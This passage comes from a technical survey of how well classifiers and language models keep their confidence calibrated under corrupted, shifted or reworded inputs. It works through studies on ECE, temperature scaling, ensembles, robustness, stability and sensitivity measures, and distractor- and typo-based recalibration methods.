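| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Calibration scores on clean data cannot distinguish A from B. Under noise, B is calibrated because its confidence fell with accuracy, but a measure that simply rewarded steady confidence would rank A higher. Whether confidence should change depends on what happens to accuracy. If the noise had left accuracy at 0.9, A would have been calibrated and B would have been underconfident by 0.3.

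B is calibrated under noise but not very informative. Like the classifier that reported 0.818 for every answer, it doesn't help its user pick out the doubtful cases.

Probabilities can also change without changing ECE. Suppose a model gives half its inputs a confidence of 0.8 and the other half 1.0, and is right on 80% and 100% of them respectively. If noise moves every confidence to 0.9 but leaves the answers unchanged, overall accuracy is still 0.9, so ECE and MCE are both 0 before and after. But every probability has moved by 0.1, and confidence no longer distinguishes the inputs the model always gets right from those it gets wrong 20% of the time. If the inputs within each half are equally hard, grouping loss has risen from 0 to 0.01.

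*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives an exact condition for a model to stay calibrated when its inputs change. It assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the true probability for any given input does not. Under this assumption, the frequency of the outcome at a given confidence stays the same if and only if the average true probability of the inputs that receive that confidence stays the same. This follows almost directly from the definition of calibration, but it shows that a model can stay calibrated even when the new inputs don't resemble the old ones.

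In their example, the input is a single number x, and both the model's probability and the true probability depend only on how far x is from zero. At both x = −1 and x = 1, the model predicts 0.75 and the true probability is 0.5. Replacing mostly negative inputs with mostly positive ones leaves the calibration error unchanged. Model A fails the condition because the pictures it scores at 0.9 have an average chance of 0.9 when clean and 0.6 when noisy.

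### The first comparisons under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods on inputs that differ from the training data. Temperature scaling and similar corrections were already standard, and researchers mostly judged them on clean test sets. These corrections fell short on the shifted inputs, as did several other methods, while some methods that average over several models did surprisingly well.

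Two years later, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, looked more closely at corrections fitted after training. They skewed CIFAR-10 pictures increasingly until the networks did no better than chance. The networks' outputs became more uncertain as the skew increased, but calibration error also rose because confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. In another example, a network misclassified an object photographed from an unusual viewpoint as a handkerchief, with a confidence of 0.91. Standard correction lowered this only to 0.85.

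Results on artificial corruptions may not carry over to the changes a model encounters in use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner and tissue slides stained by a different protocol. They combined five training methods with ten methods of correcting confidence after training.

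Models that started from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on very broad data, were clearly better calibrated on both familiar and shifted images than models trained from scratch. A further test indicated that this was due to the pretraining rather than the size of the models. Ensembles of three models were also better calibrated than their members, as Ovadia and colleagues had found. But on five of the eight datasets, methods that improved calibration under shift tended to worsen it on familiar data. An evaluator who chose among those methods by their ECE on familiar data would often have picked the wrong one for shifted data.

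### Clean rankings under corruption

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's ECE on clean images predicts its ECE on corrupted ones. They took 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on top of each for four satellite and aerial datasets. They then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five severities.

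On clean images the encoders' average accuracy was 0.84. At the middle severity of corruption, it fell to 0.66 under blur, 0.34 under cloud and 0.15 under sensor noise. Almost every model became overconfident, and more so as the severity rose. An untrained encoder made of random filters had an ECE of 0.039 on clean images, about the same as the trained encoders' average. Under the heaviest cloud it had the highest ECE, 0.82, while the best encoder had 0.32.

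The encoders' ranking by clean ECE barely predicted their ranking under cloud. At middle severity, the rank correlation between the two was 0.07, which means that about 54% of encoder pairs kept their order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Clean accuracy predicted ECE under cloud slightly better, with a correlation of 0.27. The rankings at middle and top severity had a much higher correlation of 0.72, so the encoders did differ consistently in how they responded to cloud. With only 16 encoders, none of these correlations is precise, but agreement with the clean ranking fell as severity rose under all three corruptions.

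Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images were more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs, under every corruption and severity. Their internal representations also changed less when the image was corrupted. Average similarity to the clean version was 0.82, against 0.61 for the encoders pretrained on photographs. This resembles model A. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this stability explains the overconfidence, because the classifier on top receives nearly the same numbers as before and so returns nearly the same confidence. They offer this only as a hypothesis, since the two groups also differ in architecture and size. One encoder, Panopticon, also had stable representations but was the least overconfident of all.

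The heaviest cloud covers the whole picture, so no model could be expected to name the scene correctly. A model can still be calibrated on unreadable images if the probability it gives each class matches how common that class is. The cloud therefore explains the loss of accuracy but not the overconfidence.

Accuracy and similar measures do not reliably show how much corrupted inputs damage calibration. *CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 encoders on skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, using five kinds of degradation at three severities. It measured how much each encoder lost in calibration and in discrimination (how well its probabilities separate patients with a condition from those without it). Across 43 combinations of encoder and dataset, the two losses had a correlation of 0.63, so the loss of discrimination accounts for only about 40% (0.63 squared)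 of the variation in the loss of calibration.

Corrupted inputs can damage calibration without reducing discrimination, because discrimination depends only on how predictions are ranked. If noise doubled two patients' predicted risks from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.6, the second patient would still rank above the first, but the probabilities would be wrong. On degraded skin photographs, the encoders MedGemma and MedSigLIP still discriminated well, but their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094. LLaVA-Med's ECE on retinal photographs rose by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. On chest X-rays, no encoder's ECE rose by more than 0.038, but that figure averages separate ECEs for 14 findings, so it is not directly comparable with the others. Lin and colleagues combine several properties into one reliability score, but its robustness component counts only lost discrimination, so the score leaves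 out the damage corruption does to calibration.

### Sharp pictures of unfamiliar things

A model can lose accuracy even on clear images if they show something new. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to recognize broad categories such as "dog" from some of their subtypes, then tested them on other subtypes of the same categories. On a version of ImageNet with 25 categories, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91% on familiar subtypes to 61% on new ones, while its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. Its ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.217.

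Su and colleagues tested whether any loss of accuracy would have had this effect by applying the 15 corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich to pictures of the familiar subtypes. For each corruption, they worked out the severity that would reduce accuracy as much as the new subtypes did, then compared the loss of confidence. The figures below are percentage points for ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Accuracy lost | Confidence lost on new subtypes | Confidence lost under corruption |
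|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | about 30 | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| Living-17 (animals) | about 32 | 8.9 | 19.0 |
| Nonliving-26 (man-made objects) | about 39 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders of species | about 13 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Average | about 28 | 9.9 | 17.3 |

On average, confidence fell by 9.9 points for new subtypes and by 17.3 for corrupted inputs. Su and colleagues conclude that the network reacts to visible degradation but not to novelty. Even for corrupted inputs, confidence fell too little, because accuracy dropped by 28 points and the network remained overconfident.

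The uncertainty about a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar dog breed is almost purely epistemic, because a person could name the category and training on more breeds would help the network. Corruption removes information from the picture, so part of the uncertainty it adds is aleatoric. The network's confidence responded less to unfamiliar breeds, where the uncertainty was mostly epistemic, than to corruption.

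Other results in the same experiments support this reading. The network had trained on 117 subtypes of dog and stayed well calibrated on new breeds. It was most overconfident in categories with few training subtypes. When Su and colleagues held the number of training images fixed and raised the number of subtypes per category from one to four, the rise in ECE on new subtypes shrank from 0.31 to 0.23. They trained these networks from scratch. On ImageNet, starting from a pretrained network reduced the rise in ECE from 0.192 to 0.128 and made the responses to novelty and corruption more similar.

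Confidence can also stay the same when inputs are corrupted. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) showed 100 photographs of food to two small models that answer questions about images, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, and asked them to choose among four dishes. Ferdous degraded the photographs in six ways, including compression, blur and glare, and recorded Qwen2-VL's stated confidence and the average probability it gave to the words of its answer.

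Most of the degradations hardly affected accuracy, but severe low light cut Qwen2-VL's from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its word probability by 0.06, so ECE was 0.650 for stated confidence and 0.606 for word probability. Qwen2-VL in low light closely resembles model A, but with a larger drop in accuracy. SmolVLM's accuracy also fell sharply, from 0.97 to 0.42, and its word probabilities hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Both models have about two billion parameters, and Ferdous did not test whether larger models do better.

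In milder conditions, ECE was low for both word probabilities and stated confidence, but only the word probabilities were useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Under the strongest motion blur, Qwen2-VL was right 93% of the time. Its word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.96, so they nearly always ranked a right answer above a wrong one, while its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.57, little better than chance. These figures are rough because they are based on only about seven wrong answers. The comparison on clean images is even less reliable, because an accuracy of 0.99 on 100 photographs leaves only one wrong answer to detect.

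### A lower ECE from fewer answers

Corruption can appear to improve calibration if the model is allowed to decline to answer. In the worked example, if the classifier answered only the 600 cases with a confidence of 0.95, its accuracy would rise from 0.818 to 0.93 and its ECE would fall from 0.042 to 0.02, even though its probabilities had not changed.

*Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, by Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, reports tests of two models for search-and-rescue robots on simulated pictures of a disaster arena and on photographs of a physical copy of it. One of the models, YOLOv8m-seg, labels regions of a picture as grass, wood and so on, and leaves a pixel unlabelled if its confidence is below a threshold.

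| | Simulated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| Accuracy on scored pixels | 0.540 | 0.985 |
| Share of all pixels labelled | 6.0% | 1.0% |

When the model moved from simulation to reality, it stopped labelling most of what it used to label, which was not much to begin with, yet its ECE and accuracy improved enormously. Both scores cover only labelled pixels, the small part of the scene where the model was nearly certain and nearly always right. An ECE of 0.035 therefore doesn't help a robot that has to cross the other 99%. Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend reporting the share of the input that a model labels alongside its ECE, which would have exposed the problem at once.

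The other model assigns a class to every small square patch of terrain. Its ECE rose from 0.385 in simulation to 0.403 on real photographs, a difference that could be due to chance after accounting for the similarity between patches from the same photograph. An evaluator comparing ECE on the real photographs would have strongly preferred YOLO, even though the two scores cover different tasks and very different shares of the scene.

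### Temperature scaling fitted on other data

Researchers usually fit temperature scaling on clean data. Model A is already calibrated there, so the best temperature is 1, which changes nothing, and ECE under noise stays at 0.3. Temperature scaling can only remove an error that the model makes on the fitting data. Whether it helps under shift depends on whether the model makes a similar error there, as four studies illustrate.

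| Study and shift | ECE before the shift, uncorrected | ECE after the shift, uncorrected | ECE after the shift, with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehmann and colleagues, satellite-pretrained encoders under cloud | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Su and colleagues, new species | 0.103 | 0.193 | 0.083 |
| Ferdous, severe low light | 0.090 | 0.650 | 0.756 |
| Argüello Ron and colleagues, terrain patches | 0.385 | 0.403 | 0.067 |
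| Argüello Ron and colleagues, YOLO | 0.448 | 0.035 | 0.642 |

The satellite encoders were like model A. They were almost calibrated on the 400 clean images used for fitting, so temperature scaling did not change their average ECE under cloud. For encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, temperature scaling raised the average ECE under cloud from 0.241 to 0.251.

The terrain classifier was as badly overconfident on real photographs as in simulation, so one correction worked for both. The species classifier was moderately overconfident on familiar species and more overconfident on new ones, so the correction helped on new species but was too small.

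In both failures, temperature scaling moved confidence in the wrong direction. Qwen2-VL was slightly underconfident on clean photographs, with confidence of about 0.90 and accuracy of 99%. Ferdous therefore obtained a temperature of 0.5, which raises confidence. In the dark, where accuracy was 0.22, this raised confidence from about 0.87 to about 0.98. YOLO was overconfident in simulation, which led to a temperature of 19. On real photographs, where its predictions were 98.5% correct, that temperature cut confidence to roughly 0.34.

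A more flexible correction does not solve this. Su and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately. On Living-17, its ECE on new subtypes was 0.253, compared with 0.196 for temperature scaling, probably because it overfit the familiar subtypes.

### Repairs with and without noisy data

Several methods can improve calibration on corrupted inputs without needing examples of the corruption. Pretraining and ensembling both helped in the experiments of Roschewitz and colleagues, and combining them worked best. Under shift, calibrating each ensemble member before averaging worked better than calibrating the average. But the benefit of an ensemble depends on how much its members differ. Lehmann and colleagues trained five classifiers on the same frozen encoder, so all five received the same distorted features from a cloudy image. Averaging their predictions helped somewhat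 at moderate severity, but with one encoder, Prithvi, it increased ECE by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud.

Another option is to change how the network is trained. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full certainty, with a penalty on predictions that concentrate probability on one class. Without any correction after training, networks trained from scratch this way had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets.

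For single models, the most reliable repair was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data used to fit the correction. When Roschewitz and colleagues added textures amounting to about a tenth of that data, calibration under shift improved on all eight datasets, even for medical scans. A method designed for shift did no better than temperature scaling once both used the textures. The likely explanation is that fitting on pictures that belong to no class makes the correction lower confidence more, which helps on shifted data, where networks are usually overconfident. That would also explain why the textures often worsened calibration on familiar images and in ensembles, whose averaged predictions are already less confident.

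Lehmann and colleagues found the same trade-off with a Gaussian-process classifier, which represents uncertainty about the function it fits. Without any cloudy training images, the classifier roughly halved ECE on severely cloudy images, but it tripled ECE on clean images from 0.036 to 0.108.

Tomani and colleagues added random noise to the labelled validation pictures, at ten strengths from none to enough to reduce the network's accuracy to chance, and fitted the usual corrections to the result. They then tested on other distortions, such as rotation and blur. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, average ECE was 0.323 without correction, 0.158 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.053 with a temperature fitted on the noisy pictures. For VGG19 on ImageNet, however, fitting the temperature on noisy pictures raised average ECE from 0.045 to 0.093, though another type of correction fitted on them lowered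 it to 0.029.

Model A shows how averaging over clean and noisy pictures can hide calibration errors. Temperature scaling fitted on an equal mixture of the two would lower A's confidence from 0.9 to 0.75, its average accuracy on the mixture. ECE on the mixture would then be 0, but A would be underconfident by 0.15 on clean pictures and overconfident by 0.15 on noisy ones. As with grouping loss, no correction that uses only the confidence can remove both errors. Tomani and colleagues pooled all ten strengths of each distortion before computing ECE, so errors of this kind could partly cancel in their figures.

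Other repairs need inputs from the new conditions, though not necessarily labels. Dong and colleagues train a second output on the same network to estimate the true probability of each class. They then adjust the network until, at every level of confidence, the average estimate is the same for old and new inputs. Because the second output is trained only on labels for the old inputs, its estimates on the new ones may be wrong in the same way as the confidence they are meant to correct.

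They tested the method on transfers between collections of digits. The hardest transfer was to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where LeNet-5, a small network, had an ECE of 0.619 without correction. Temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.613, the new method lowered it to 0.215, and a correction fitted with SVHN labels lowered it to 0.010. On the easier transfer to MNIST, the ECE was 0.273 without correction, 0.277 with temperature scaling, 0.085 with the new method, and 0.003 with a correction fitted with MNIST labels.

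Su and colleagues would also have needed labels from the new conditions. A temperature fitted on the new subtypes closed most of the gap, but using it in practice requires knowing which pictures show a new subtype. The network's confidence does not identify these pictures well. A confidence threshold that flagged 5% of pictures of familiar subtypes flagged between 12% and 16% of pictures of new ones on the three ImageNet-based datasets, and only 6% on iNaturalist.

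## Measures of how confidence responds to changed inputs

Rewording a question should not change a model's confidence in its answer, but blacking out the part of a picture that shows the answer should lower it. In both cases, confidence should change by as much as the true probability that the answer is right. Nobody can observe that probability for a single input, so a drop in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 does not by itself show whether the input lost information or the model overreacted to a harmless change. An evaluator has to determine the change's effect separately, either by comparing accuracy before and after, as with models A and B, or by designing the change so that its effect is clear in advance.

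Harmlessly rewording a question can reveal errors in a model's confidence even when the right answer is unknown. If the model's answer stays the same, its chance of being right has not changed, so its confidence should not change either. If the answer changes, at most one of the two answers is right, so the two confidences should add up to no more than 1. Suppose a model answers "25%" with confidence 0.95, and "100%" with confidence 0.95 after the rewording. The confidences add up to 1.9, which is 0.9 over the limit, so at least one of them is too high by 0.45 or more.

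### Removing the evidence

Confidence in the substantive answers should most clearly fall when all of them are wrong. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) creates this case in multiple-choice medical questions by replacing the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". High confidence in any other option is then a mistake.

Changes in confidence are harder to interpret when only part of the evidence is removed. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cut the number of video frames from 18 to 6, and the model's average stated confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. The entropy of its answer probabilities also hardly changed. Such a small drop in confidence is clearly a failure for questions about events in the missing frames, but six frames may be enough to answer other questions.

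*Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026) hid the part of each picture that the question was about, in four steps. Accuracy fell from 0.642 to 0.358, while geometric mean confidence fell less, from about 0.73 to 0.57. Confidence did not fall consistently for individual pictures, and it rose in 307 of 704 steps (44%). At least one rise occurred in 92% of the 176 sequences, but this adds little to the per-step rate, because four independent steps with a 44% chance of a rise would produce at least one in about 90% of sequences.

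Evidence can also become less reliable without being removed. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), missing information lowered a model's confidence by about 4.8 points, but conflicting information had no significant effect. A test that only removes information would not measure the effect of conflict.

### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures for language models, none of which needs correct answers. In the paper, $f(y, x, t)$ is the confidence in answer $y$ to question $x$ under prompt $t$.

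Prompt robustness measures how little confidence varies when the instructions change but the answer does not. For each question i, let $I_i$ be the set of prompts that lead to an answer with the same meaning as the one from a default prompt. Then

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Std}_{m \in I_i}\, f(y_i^{(m)}, x_i, t_m)$$

where Std is the standard deviation. For answer stability, the prompt stays fixed and the model answers each question several times. A judge, in this case the language model GPT-4o, groups the answers by meaning. Stability uses the largest group, $Y_i^{\max}$:

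$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Std}_{y \in Y_i^{\max}}\, f(y, x_i, t)$$

Answer sensitivity compares the largest group with the smallest. Let $\Delta(A, B)$ be the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from group A and an answer from group B. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\,\Delta(Y_i^{\max}, Y_i^{\min}) - \Delta(Y_i^{\max}, Y_i^{\max})\,\bigr|$$

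Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia four times. Three answers are "Canberra" in slightly different words, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one is "Sydney", with a confidence of 0.3. The standard deviation of confidence within the Canberra group is 0.08, so stability is 0.92. The average difference in confidence is 0.50 between the groups and 0.09 within the Canberra group, so sensitivity is 0.41.

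If the model had instead given its Canberra answers confidences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and "Sydney" 0.7, both scores would be unchanged. Because sensitivity is computed without correct answers, it can show that confidence differs between answers, but not that the better answer gets more of it. A difference between two wrong answers also raises sensitivity, even though both may deserve a confidence near zero.

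### An estimator that ignores the answer

To show why sensitivity matters, Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each. They drew each question's probability of a correct answer uniformly between 0 and 1 and compared four ways of assigning confidence.

| Estimator | Confidence it gives | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
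| Constant | The question's chance of a right answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 1 with that chance, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Prior | Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The "constant" estimator gives all ten answers to a question the same confidence, so it cannot rank right answers above wrong ones within that question. Its ECE is still nearly zero, and its AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC is high because easy questions have more right answers and get higher confidence.

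Whether this is a defect depends on the use. The constant estimator could help someone decide which questions to pass to a human expert, but it could not help someone choose the best of ten answers to the same question. Its grouping loss is zero if the input is only the question, because the estimator then gives exactly the true probability. If the input includes the answer, the loss is 0.17, which is the estimator's whole Brier score.

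The random estimator also does not use the answer, but its sensitivity is 0.18 because its confidence fluctuates randomly. Only its low stability reveals the problem, so sensitivity means little on its own.

### Ten estimators on 11 language models

Xia and colleagues then tested ten real estimators on 11 language models, using 1,000 questions from each of four collections of factual questions. They varied the instructions in ten ways to measure robustness, and sampled ten answers per question to measure stability and sensitivity. Access limits left only five estimators for GPT-4o. These are averages across models for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

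| Estimator | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the model's hidden states | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| P(IK), a trained classifier that reads only the question | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Confidence stated in words or numbers | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
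| The same after Platt scaling | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| P(True), which asks the model if its answer is true | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| SAPLMA, a trained classifier that reads the end of the answer | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.23 |

The estimator with the lowest ECE could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. P(IK) behaved like the constant estimator, with a sensitivity of zero, yet it had the best average rank across all measures and datasets. Nearly every estimator had high robustness and stability but low sensitivity, and larger models did only slightly better.

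Some of this pattern comes from how widely each estimator's scores are spread. Platt scaling passes every confidence through the same S-shaped curve, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so AUROC stayed at 0.70. But it squeezed the confidences together, which raised robustness and stability and cut sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.05. Across models and estimators, stability and sensitivity had a rank correlation of about −0.80. A comparison that first adjusted for this spread would be fairer.

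Xia and colleagues also tested whether sensitivity is related to correctness. For P(True), sensitivity averaged 0.35 when one of the two groups of answers was right and the other wrong, and 0.23 when both were right or both wrong. For the probability of the answer's words, the averages were 0.20 and 0.18, so most of that estimator's sensitivity was unrelated to correctness.

High average robustness can hide extreme cases. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave the same answer across all ten prompts to a question about the element with the symbol Ti, but its stated confidence was 1 five times and 0 five times. Robustness for that question was 0.50, the lowest possible value, because numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. The robustness of stated confidence still averaged 0.99 on TriviaQA. That average would be possible even if confidence split evenly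 between 0 and 1 on 2% of questions and stayed constant on the rest. Testing ten prompts also can't establish the largest possible change in confidence, which would require certified bounds.

The robustness measure leaves out prompts that change the model's answer. This is reasonable because confidence may rightly differ between answers, but it removes many of the cases where the model is least sure. On PopQA, whose questions are often about obscure subjects, 64% of prompts remained, compared with 88% on TriviaQA. The share of excluded prompts is itself informative, and an evaluator could also check whether the model's confidences in conflicting answers add up to more than 1.

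Robustness also depends on which instructions change. For stated confidence, it was 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer, but 0.913 when they reworded the request for a confidence level, for example by asking for "certainty" or a percentage.

### Should uncertainty rise with corruption?

Seedat and Kanan (2019), in *Towards calibrated and scalable uncertainty representations for neural networks*, proposed almost the opposite. They argued that no model can stay perfectly calibrated on damaged images, so a good model's uncertainty and ECE should both rise with the damage, ideally with a correlation of 1.

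One study compared five ways of estimating a network's uncertainty on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that had been rotated by up to 180 degrees or had noise added. The study's own method, which samples many versions of the network's weights, had a correlation of 0.91 between expected calibration error and uncertainty, compared with 0.66 for an ensemble of 12 networks and 0.51 for Monte Carlo dropout.

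However, a high correlation is a poor target. Model B's confidence falls exactly as far as its accuracy, so its ECE is zero at every severity and the correlation is undefined. A model whose confidence fell only half as far as its accuracy would be overconfident on every damaged image but could have a correlation of 1. Correlation also ignores the size of the changes, so it could be high even if confidence fell only from 0.90 to 0.89 while accuracy fell sharply.

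A larger change to an input does not always remove more information, either. A handwritten 8 rotated by 180 degrees still looks like an 8, whereas a 6 looks like a 9. Uncertainty about the 8 should therefore be lower at 180 degrees than at 90, even though the rotation is larger.

### Consistency as confidence

Other researchers use a model's response to changes to set its confidence. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Calibration*, make T slightly altered copies of an input, $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_T$, and use the share that the network puts in class k as its confidence in k:

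$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(\tilde{x}_t) = k\bigr]$$

They go further and define a model as perfectly calibrated if its confidence equals this share for a suitable set of copies. The result depends on which copies count as suitable. Suppose the measurements of two equally common classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −1 and +1, and the classifier picks the class by the sign of the measurement. At a measurement of 0.5, the true probability of the right-hand class is 0.73. If we repeatedly add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.85 to that measurement, it stays positive 72% of the time, which nearly matches the true probability. With a standard deviation of 0.1 it almost always stays positive, and with 5 it does so only 54% of the time.

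Tao and colleagues found the same dependence in a simulation with two overlapping groups of points. At the best noise strength, consistency was within 0.3 percentage points of the true probability on average. Averaging over points with similar confidence, as ECE does, was off by 0.57 points at best. On real photographs, mild changes such as shifting or mirroring the picture improved calibration. Stronger colour changes lowered accuracy and sharply raised ECE, because the altered copies had lost information.

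The final method adds noise to the network's raw scores instead of the image, which takes much less computation. It lowered ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.175 to 0.013, compared with 0.057 for temperature scaling. On ImageNet, ECE fell from 0.038 to 0.015, compared with 0.021 for temperature scaling.

Adding noise to the raw scores only converts the existing scores into new probabilities, so it does not test how the network responds to a changed picture. If the noise followed a Gumbel distribution, the share of draws each class wins would converge to exactly the probability that temperature scaling gives. Tao and colleagues used uniform or Gaussian noise, which gives a differently shaped correction. They chose the noise's type and strength by minimizing ECE on held-out data, so a low ECE on similar test data is not surprising. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, logarithmic loss was worse than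 with the other methods. One likely reason is that a class that wins none of the 1,000 draws gets a probability of zero, which greatly increases the loss if that class is right.

They explain the improvement using CIFAR-10 predictions made with more than 99% confidence. The gap between the two highest raw scores was much smaller for wrong predictions than for right ones, so noise could change the wrong ones more easily.

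### Distracting the model

Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, test whether a language model sticks to its answer when someone argues for another. Their method suits tasks with a fixed list of labels. It first records the model's answer $\hat{y}$ and confidence p, then asks again with a distractor for each of the other labels, such as a statement that Wikipedia gives that label as the answer. If the model answers $\tilde{y}_j$ with confidence $p_j$ after distractor j, the method computes

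$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\tilde{y}_j \ne \hat{y}]\,p_j, \qquad \delta = \Bigl|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\Bigr|, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta + \epsilon}$$

Here μ measures how often and how confidently the model switches, δ measures how much its average confidence shifts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A higher λ should mean a more reliable answer. The method rescales λ to run from 0 to 10, then uses a curve fitted on 200 labelled examples to convert it to a factor between 0 and 1. It multiplies the original confidence by this factor, so it can lower confidence but never raise it.

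The formula has a weakness, which appears if the original confidence is 0.90 and there are two distractors.

| Response to the distractors | μ | δ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its answer twice, with confidence 0.90 and 0.80 | 0 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Keeps it once with 0.90, switches once with 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Switches twice, with 0.901 each time | 0.901 | 0.001 | 99 |

The model in the bottom row changes its answer every time but gets the highest reliability score, because it is as confident in its new answers as it was in its original one. Jawad and Caragea intended the score to fall towards zero when a model switches repeatedly.

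In tests on six models, the method nevertheless lowered average ECE from 0.23 to 0.07. For Qwen3 8B it also raised AUROC on all four datasets tested, for example from 0.70 to 0.78 on commonsense questions. The rise in AUROC is better evidence than the fall in ECE. Rescaling confidence alone cannot improve the ranking of answers, so the distractors must have provided some information about which answers were wrong.

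The comparison with temperature scaling is less convincing. On a task with two labels, Qwen3 8B was right about 60% of the time with a confidence near 1, and temperature scaling lowered its ECE only from 0.395 to 0.388. A large enough temperature can bring confidence down to 0.5, so the fit was probably poor. The method achieved little on the two proprietary models when it had to rely on their stated confidence. It changed GPT-4o-mini's ECE from 0.119 to between 0.109 and 0.122, depending on the type of distractor.

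Jawad and Caragea treat susceptibility to distraction as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, reasoning that irrelevant information should not change the output of a model that has learned the answer. But a claim that Wikipedia gives another answer is relevant. If the user is usually truthful, the model should give that claim some weight, and a model that never does so may be too insensitive to evidence.

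### Misspelt questions

A model that reads "nubmers" correctly is unaffected by the typo, but one that misreads it may solve a different problem. *DisCal* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) misspelt 30% of the words in arithmetic problems but left the numbers unchanged. The accuracy of a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters fell from 85.7% to 59.1%, and its ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.358. If the model was overconfident throughout, these figures imply that its average confidence hardly moved, from about 95.4% to 94.9%, which would make it almost exactly like model A.

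Their correction asks the model the misspelt question five times. It computes the entropy H of the five answers and the share S that gives the most common answer. It then multiplies the model's confidence C in its first answer by a factor that falls with H and rises with S:

$$\hat{C} = C \cdot \sigma(w_H H + w_S S + b)$$

Here σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues fitted $w_H$, $w_S$ and b on misspelt training problems. The untrained version in the table sets them to −1, 1 and 0. The figures are for the same DeepSeek model on misspelt school-level (GSM8K) and competition (AIME) problems.

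| Source of confidence | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.358 | 0.577 | 0.472 | 0.685 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.141 | 0.812 | 0.282 | 0.744 |
| DisCal, untrained | 0.125 | 0.843 | 0.108 | 0.888 |
| DisCal, trained | 0.049 | 0.849 | 0.080 | 0.890 |

Training mainly improved ECE. The gain in AUROC came from asking the model repeatedly and combining the results, and the untrained version already had nearly all of that gain. DisCal never compares the misspelt question with a clean one, so it measures how much the model's responses vary on a single input, not how they change when the input changes. This makes it practical, because users do not supply a clean copy.

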